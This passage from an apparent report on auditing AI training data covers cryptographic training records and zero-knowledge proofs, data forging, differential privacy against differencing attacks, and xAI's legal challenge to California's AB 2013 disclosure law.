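Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating with less compute, using summary statistics from each training step. These statistics exposed strong tampering, but only re-running segments of training could expose a fabricated run that reused statistics from a real one. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, and the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trains a comparison model.

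### Recording every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use a separate program to monitor the training and write a signed record as it happens. For every update, the program stores hashes of the data batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. Each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. At random moments, the program replays an update to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

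The fingerprint makes it harder to cheat between replays. Liu and Sharma prove that a false update must either change the fingerprint or alter many weights at once, which makes the update easier to detect in a replay. A single false update can still go undetected if no replay checks it.

An auditor can later check whether a particular passage was in the recorded batches and get an exact answer. For the honey page, this would be far more reliable than membership inference, though it would miss a paraphrase, which would have different hashes. The system worked on language models with 100 million to two billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without the system.

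The low cost depends on Liu and Sharma's assumption that the developer can't copy or modify the program that signs the record. They disguise the program's code, but it runs on the developer's own machines, and a developer with a lot at stake would have a strong reason to try. They also designed the system for models whose weights are public, so an auditor of a closed model would need special access to the weights to confirm that the record belongs to that model.

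### Proofs that hide the data

A developer can also prove facts about its training without showing an auditor the data or the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file without revealing it. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the hidden file is true and reveals nothing else. To make the proof, the developer translates a computation into a very large set of equations and proves that it knows hidden values that satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof, usually in a fraction of a second.

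Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAudit on this principle:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every training item and uses public random numbers to fix their order.
2. It trains the model and proves, batch by batch, that each change to the weights followed from the committed data.
3. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
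4. The auditor proposes a function of the data and weights, such as the number of documents that mention honey and babies but not botulism.
5. If the developer agrees to answer, it computes the result and proves that it used the committed files.

The proof covers every update, including those that sampling could miss, so a developer could not add the honey page to one batch without committing to it. But if the proof starts from a public pretrained model, as in the image experiments, it does not cover the data used to train that model.

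The largest image model tested was MobileNet v2, which has about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than with ordinary training.

Some of the audits were affordable. Proving that none of 1,020 flower photographs resembled a rightsholder's picture cost $108, or about ten cents each. An audit that trained a small film recommender twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations cost $8,456. An auditor would want the same comparison for the honey page. However, at ten cents per item, the similarity check alone would cost $6 billion for the 60 billion text sequences in Cheng and colleagues' example of a large corpus.

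Proving the training of larger networks is also very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs 882 seconds to prove each training step of a network with ten million parameters. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take six months, and GPT-2 small is more than ten times larger than that network.

ZKAudit also doesn't verify the quality of the data. If someone had planted poisoned documents in the corpus, the developer could still produce a valid proof that it trained on them. The auditor's function would detect them only if it checked for the right thing.

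A dishonest developer could design its training data to pass a particular audit, then train on that data honestly. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a model trained this way passed a test with over 99% accuracy on the audit's questions but scored below 30% on new questions of the same kind. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published schemes for certifying models were at least partly vulnerable. They propose that the auditor use fresh test data, independent of both the model and its training data.

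### What the newer proofs certify

Since 2025, researchers have applied zero-knowledge proofs to much larger language models, mostly by proving less about the training. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) is meant for cases such as a hospital that wants a chatbot to answer only from approved records. The hospital signs a description of its dataset. The developer fine-tunes a model and commits to the difference between the old and new weights. With each answer, the developer sends a proof that the hospital's signature is valid, that the weight difference was calculated correctly, and that the proof belongs to this question and answer.

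Namazi and colleagues present their proof as evidence that the model learned from the approved dataset, but it does not show that training on those records caused the change in the weights. A developer could fine-tune on other data, commit to the resulting change in weights and still attach the hospital's genuine signature. Their formal definition of a forgery covers only descriptions that the hospital never signed, so it excludes this case. They suggest adding a separate proof of training, which would bring back the overhead they had avoided.

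The ZKPROV paper reports a test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. It gives proving times of 1.5 seconds in one place and 122 seconds in another, without explaining the difference.

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, released in October 2026, does not involve the training data. The developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses some text, then proves the model's loss on that text or its score on another agreed measure. This order, which Luck and colleagues recommend, prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the text.

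The researchers estimated that the proofs for 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the times, so they did not produce a complete proof for a real 13-billion-parameter model.

An auditor could use such a system to get a trustworthy loss for the honey page from a service that normally hides log-probabilities. The auditor would still have to decide whether a low loss meant that the developer had trained on the page, which raises all the problems of membership inference.

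| System | What the auditor receives | What a successful check shows | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Data, code and checkpoints | The listed data probably accounts for most of the training | 1 billion parameters |
| Training Witnesses | A signed record and the final weights | Whether a passage was in the recorded batches, if the record is honest | 2 billion |
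| ZKAudit | Commitments, proofs and the model's design | The committed data produced the committed weights | None (images and film ratings only) |
| ZKPROV | Commitments and proofs | The developer holds a signed dataset description and a certain change in weights | 8 billion |
| zkLLMPoT | Commitments, proofs and the model's design | The committed model has a certain score on the auditor's text | 13 billion (estimated) |

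### Can a record fit two datasets?

Even a record that passes every check may not identify the data. In each training step, the developer averages the gradients of all the items in a batch before adjusting the weights. Suppose that, for one weight, the honey page has a gradient of 1 and a car manual has a gradient of 5, so the average is 3. Two other documents with gradients of 2 and 4 also average 3 and would move the weight by the same amount. The developer could list those two instead, and an auditor who re-ran the step would get the same checkpoint.

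Researchers call this forging. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses it to argue that a valid training record shows only that a model could have come from a dataset. If a second valid record leaves out the honey page, neither record can prove whether the developer used the page.

A real forgery has to match billions of weights at once, which is much harder than matching one. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof that this is still possible in principle. For any margin of error above zero, the chance of a successful forgery approaches 100% as the batches grow, provided the developer can draw unlimited data from the same source. This is because very large batches from one source have nearly the same average gradient, whichever documents they contain.

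In practice, the known forgeries are easy to detect. Suliman and colleagues found that the forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences that arise when someone honestly re-runs a training step. An auditor who allows only for normal rounding would reject them. They also suspect that computing an exact forgery from valid data may be infeasible even for simple models, but they haven't proved this, and someone may invent a better attack.

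Choi and colleagues' seed adds another obstacle, because replacing one document would change the required order of all the others. The theoretical limit therefore matters most for records that a developer could assemble freely after training. Without any record, an auditor has to rely on membership inference, which Zhang and colleagues reject as proof.

### What the developer has to record

For any of these checks to work later, the developer has to save the following while it trains the model:

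- a hash of every item in the form the model received it, after cleaning, for every stage of training
- the order of the batches and all the random seeds
- the code, the settings, and the versions of the hardware and software
- checkpoints that include the optimizer's internal state, because an auditor can't correctly resume training from the weights alone
- for reinforcement learning, the tasks, the model's attempts and the scores they received
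- a hash of the final weights, so that the auditor can confirm which model the company released

If the developer also commits to the unfiltered data and the filtering code, an auditor could later check whether the filter ran as claimed.

The developer can publish a single hash instead of billions. It combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. Publishing that last hash commits the developer to every item beneath it. The developer can show that a page belongs to a tree of 60 billion items by revealing the page and about 36 other hashes. If the hashes are sorted, it can also show that the tree contains no exact copy of a given page by revealing the two neighbouring hashes between which that page's hash would fall.

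Checkpoints take up much more space. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the developer commits to a batch of checkpoints, and random numbers generated afterward determine which segments the auditor will test. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A frontier developer would have to do this at regular intervals, because it usually trains on most of its data only once.

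The developer has to publish its commitments during training, or deposit them with someone it doesn't control. If it waits to hash its files until an auditor asks about the honey page, the hashes show only what was on its disks that day, and the developer may already have deleted the page.

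## Do privacy and intellectual property justify withholding the data?

A developer that had committed to its data during training could show an auditor exactly what it used. Most developers would still refuse, because the corpus contains personal information, trade secrets, other people's copyrighted work and details that an attacker could exploit. These are good reasons not to publish the corpus, but weaker reasons to refuse an auditor who has promised confidentiality or who receives only a few counts.

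### Personal data

OpenAI and Google train on conversations with their chatbots, and a parent who asked one about a sick baby did not expect a stranger to read the exchange. Crawled pages contain home addresses, old forum posts and accounts of illness, and deleting a post online doesn't remove it from the corpus. Removing names often isn't enough, because the remaining details may identify the person. Even confirming that the corpus contains a post from a support group for people with HIV could expose its author.

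An auditor can answer many questions from totals, without reading anyone's records, but totals can leak too. Suppose a developer holds its users' occupations and towns, and lets an auditor count the users whose conversations it trained on. The auditor knows that Lerwick, a small town in Shetland, has only one midwife among those users, and asks for two counts:

- users who asked about botulism in babies: 412
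- users who asked about botulism in babies, leaving out midwives in Lerwick: 411

The difference between the two answers shows that the midwife asked about botulism, although neither answer alone would have revealed anything about her. This is called a differencing attack.

A common safeguard is to refuse any count below a minimum, such as ten. That would block a direct question about midwives in Lerwick, but both of the counts above would pass. The developer could also refuse a query whose answer is too close to an earlier one, but an attacker can combine answers in many ways, and a refusal can reveal that two groups are nearly identical. The minimum also hides rare problems from honest auditors. If the corpus contained six conversations in which a chatbot recommended honey for a baby, the auditor would not find out.

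Query limits make it harder to reconstruct a whole dataset, but the attack on the midwife needs only two queries. The limits also prevent an auditor from following up a surprising result, for instance by breaking it down by language or year. Another option is to give totals only for whole sources. A total for a forum with a million members reveals little about any of them, but a total for a personal blog describes one person's writing. The auditor also can't use such totals to tell whether a particular page was in the corpus.

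Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise to each answer, just enough to hide the effect of any one person. One person can change a count of users by at most 1, so

released count = true count + random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*.

The Laplace distribution is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The number *ε* sets the strength of the protection. One person's presence in the data can make any answer at most *e*^*ε* times more or less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the midwife is in the count. The table shows the most the answers could raise that figure.

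| *ε* for each answer | Typical noise (standard deviation) | Highest possible suspicion after one answer | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 73% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 52.5% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 141 | 50.2% | 55% |

At *ε* = 0.1, the difference between the two botulism counts would have a standard deviation of 20, enough to hide a true difference of 1. But the protection weakens with every answer. If the developer drew fresh noise each time, an auditor who asked the same question 10,000 times could average out nearly all of it. The developer therefore has to set a total budget for *ε* and stop answering when the auditor has used it up.

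How much the noise reduces accuracy depends on the question. In the enclave example, 25,000 of the 40,000 documents about honey and babies, or 62.5%, included a warning. Noise of 14 would change that share by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. But if one person might have written 100 of the documents, the noise has to be 100 times larger to hide that person, and the typical error in the share rises to about four percentage points. A count of three suspicious pages would be useless at either noise level. The auditor also needs assurance that the noise is random, since a developer could otherwise give a convenient answer and blame the noise. An enclave could generate the noise and prove that it did so.

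No choice of *ε* solves the problem for single documents, because differential privacy is designed to hide whether one person's data is present, which may be what the auditor wants to know. As a sensible compromise, the developer could give exact answers about pages that anyone can still read on the web, and about records whose owner is asking, such as a hospital checking for its own files. Auditors would get only noisy counts of private conversations. Refusing all questions would not protect the hospital's patients, because the hospital could not find out that the developer had used their records.

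### The trade secret case

Developers' claims about trade secrets are now before a US appeals court. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, the state's law on training data summaries. It posted a brief summary the next day but fears that the state will demand more. (The company has since become SpaceXAI.)

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that what distinguishes one company's model from another's depends largely on data that the others lack. Anyone building a legal chatbot would think of the courts' own websites, for example, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal library. If a developer named such a source, its rivals would go and get the same data. The complaint predicts that OpenAI would almost certainly acquire any important dataset it learned that xAI was using, according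 to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. xAI makes the same argument about the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them.

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. The Supreme Court ruled in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that a trade secret can be property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without compensation. On this basis, xAI argues that forced publication is an outright taking, because a trade secret loses its value as a secret once everyone knows it. Alternatively, it argues that the law is a regulatory taking, which a court judges by the economic damage, the purpose of the law and what the owner could reasonably have expected. xAI began collecting data in early 2023, before legislators introduced the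 bill in January 2024, and the law covers models released since January 2022.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts both claims. He knows of no case in which a company has won an outright takings claim over trade secrets. A developer with a clever rule for filtering data could report the filtering without revealing the rule. He also argues that nobody investing in such a new industry could count on it staying unregulated. California can present disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, but he concedes that this argument is weaker for models already released, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out.

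xAI also claims that the law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The result could depend on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | What the law must satisfy | Position in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that interest closely | xAI wants this test |
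| Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The district court used this test |
| *Zauderer* test | It requires only factual, uncontroversial statements, is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters want this test |

xAI argues for strict scrutiny partly because the law exempts models built for cybersecurity, aircraft and national defence. It sees this as the state favouring some viewpoints over others. Its last claim is that the law is too vague, since a company can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

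### What the court decided in March

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued (PPC Land, 2026). He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because it had disclosed only part of what the law might require and the state had not ruled out enforcement.

The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but he found xAI's trade secret claims too abstract. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts can accept evidence of trade secrets under seal, so xAI may be able to supply the missing details without disclosing them publicly.

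xAI came closer on free speech. The judge considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help customers choose between products. He found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from them. But he had too little evidence to decide whether California was asking for more than it needed, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point. He was unconvinced by the vagueness claim, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

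To suspend the law, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and a distinct possibility of winning was not enough. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* emphasises, the decision was therefore not a ruling that the law is constitutional.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

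Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, compares the summaries to ingredient labels on food and notes that xAI made a similar comparison when arguing about trade secrets in February. xAI had argued that the summaries can't be commercial speech because it has no commercial motive to publish them. The nonprofit answers that drug companies have no commercial motive to publish side effects either. It also distinguishes AB 2013 from a California social media law to which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in 2024. That law made companies reveal their opinions on politically charged topics, whereas AB 2013 requires facts, which developers can put in their own words.

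The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, also sides with California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) favours a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers filed a brief warning the court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which joined the brief, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)). This is a fair complaint about ownership, but it doesn't defeat the trade secret claim, because a new combination of public information can be a trade secret even if other people own every part of it.

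xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. It is a difficult question for California because the law's list of topics is open-ended, though one question says little about how a judge will vote. The court had published no decision as of 28 November, according to Popular AI.

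The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and developers still have to publish their summaries. xAI could lose the appeal and return with better evidence, or win it and still lose at trial. The court's reasoning may matter more than the immediate result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten laws in California, New York and Illinois that require frontier developers to disclose safety information. California's supporters expect the state to win.

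The court could also block only part of the law. On 9 November, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*).

### Does a secret survive an audit?

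xAI's case is about publication, which destroys a trade secret. Disclosure to someone with a duty of confidentiality normally does not. As evidence that training data is valuable, xAI cites court orders protecting it in lawsuits, including one by authors against OpenAI. Those orders also show that outsiders can examine training data while it stays secret. xAI complains that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential, but a confidential audit would provide one. It even argues that tests by outside certifiers would help consumers more than lists of data, although testing a model's answers can't settle most questions about its corpus.

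Hattingh accepts that disclosure to a regulator might serve some of the public's interest in the data. Such disclosure would be especially useful for details that public summaries omit and that developers have the best claim to keep secret, such as the proportions of the data mix and the exact filtering rules.

Some risk would remain, because auditors can't forget what they have read. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one company might reasonably worry about its methods reaching the other. Auditors could use separate teams and bar staff from joining a competitor for a time. Because there are few qualified auditors, both measures would make audits slower and more expensive.

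### Licences and lawsuits

A developer may have promised a publisher not to show the publisher's archive to anyone else, or not to reveal that they have a contract. If the developer breaks that promise, it could lose the data and discourage other publishers from licensing theirs.

Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so they hinder voluntary audits more than compulsory ones. Auditors rarely need to know the contract price, and developers could write an exception for auditors into future contracts. For existing contracts without an exception, the developer could ask for permission or let the auditor run a program on the archive that returns only totals.

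Developers have more to fear from lawsuits. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Anthropic won on the training claim but still paid to settle because it had also kept pirated copies. A developer that discloses its training data lets every rightsholder search it for grounds to sue, while a competitor that withholds its data may avoid being sued. Even a developer that wins has to pay its lawyers. If disclosure brings only punishment, companies will keep fewer records.

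But fear of liability is a better argument for an audit than against one. If a developer broke the law, secrecy would protect it from the people it harmed. Its customers may suffer too. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that companies buying AI products want to know whether those products could expose them to liability. If the developer acquired its data lawfully, an audit could help to prove it.

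The danger to honest developers is still a good reason to limit the purpose of an audit. An auditor investigating bad medical advice does not need to search the corpus for novels and report them to publishers' lawyers. The developer and auditor could agree that the auditor will report only on the questions it was hired to answer, leaving rightsholders to seek evidence through the courts. A law would also have to require developers to keep their records, since deleting them would otherwise be the safest response to an audit.

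### Attackers and dangerous material

Poisoning a model can take only a few hundred documents. An attacker could use a list of the sites a developer crawls to choose where to put them, and the filtering rules to get them past the filter. Publishing the list won't change a corpus the developer has already used, but the developer will probably crawl the same sites for its next model.

Filters create a second risk. When a developer removes documents that could help someone make a biological weapon, the list of removed documents becomes a guide to the most useful ones.

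Secrecy also creates security risks. Hattingh notes that outsiders need information about sources to assess the risk of poisoning. CAIDP argues that removing dangerous data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that nobody without information about the data can tell whether a developer has done this. Attackers can also guess many of the sources, such as Wikipedia, without a list. Developers could safely publish broad descriptions and the names of well-known sources, but they have a strong case for showing the filtering rules and the removed documents only to vetted auditors.

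### Which objections apply to which kind of access?

| Objection | Public release of the corpus | Confidential access for a regulator or auditor | Query-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Serious | Moderate: vetted people may read private records | Moderate: exact answers can expose individuals, though noise and a query budget reduce the risk |
| Trade secrets | Serious | Small, if the auditor keeps them | Small, unless many answers reveal the mix |
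| Licences | Serious for private archives | Depends on the contract | Usually small |
| Lawsuits | Serious | Depends on who receives the findings | Moderate: a confirmed match can support a claim |
| Poisoning and dangerous material | Serious | Small, if security is good | Small, unless answers reveal the filtering rules |

Public summaries raise the same objections as public release, but in a much weaker form, because they contain no documents and few details.

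The privacy and intellectual property objections justify a developer in refusing to publish its whole corpus, but not in refusing both query-only access and inspection of examples. Query-only access protects the developer best, but a few noisy counts won't show an auditor that a filter failed in an unexpected way. To find such failures, someone has to look at examples, under supervision if they are sensitive. A regulator may be the better choice for the most sensitive material, since its staff often have a legal duty of confidentiality, while a private auditor may be bound only by contract.

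### What the auditor needs to keep secret

Auditors also need to keep some information from developers. A developer that knew which pages an auditor suspected could delete them before the search, or train the model to answer questions about the subject of those pages correctly without fixing its other mistakes. If a publisher plants a random string in its articles, a developer that learns the string could remove it from the next corpus. Auditors may also need to protect other people. A hospital can't send a developer its patients' records to ask whether the developer already has them.

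An enclave can keep the auditor's list of pages hidden from the developer. For a simple search, a cryptographic method called private set intersection does the same job without special hardware:

1. Both sides use the same hash function to turn each of their documents into a number.
2. The auditor raises each of its numbers to a secret power *a* and sends the results to the developer. They use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to the original number.
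3. The developer raises those results to its own secret power *b* and returns them in the same order. It also raises the numbers for its whole corpus to the power *b* and sends those in random order.
4. The auditor raises the developer's numbers to the power *a*. The order of the two powers makes no difference, since (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ, so any document on both lists now has the same number on both.

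The auditor learns which of its documents are in the corpus, and the developer learns only how many documents the auditor checked. The developer would send about two terabytes for a corpus of 60 billion items, at 32 bytes per item. Anyone can test unlimited guesses against a public Data Portrait, but with this method the auditor needs the developer's help in step 3 to test each guess, so the developer can cap the number of guesses. The method finds only exact copies, and a developer could still run it on the wrong files unless it had committed to the right ones.

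Secrecy also lets the auditor cheat, for example by running many searches and reporting only the damaging results. To guard against this, the auditor can make a commitment too, by publishing a hash of its list of pages and planned tests before the audit starts. Afterwards, it can show the developer the originals so that the developer can check the findings and reply. The developer will then know those tests, so the auditor will need new ones for the next model.
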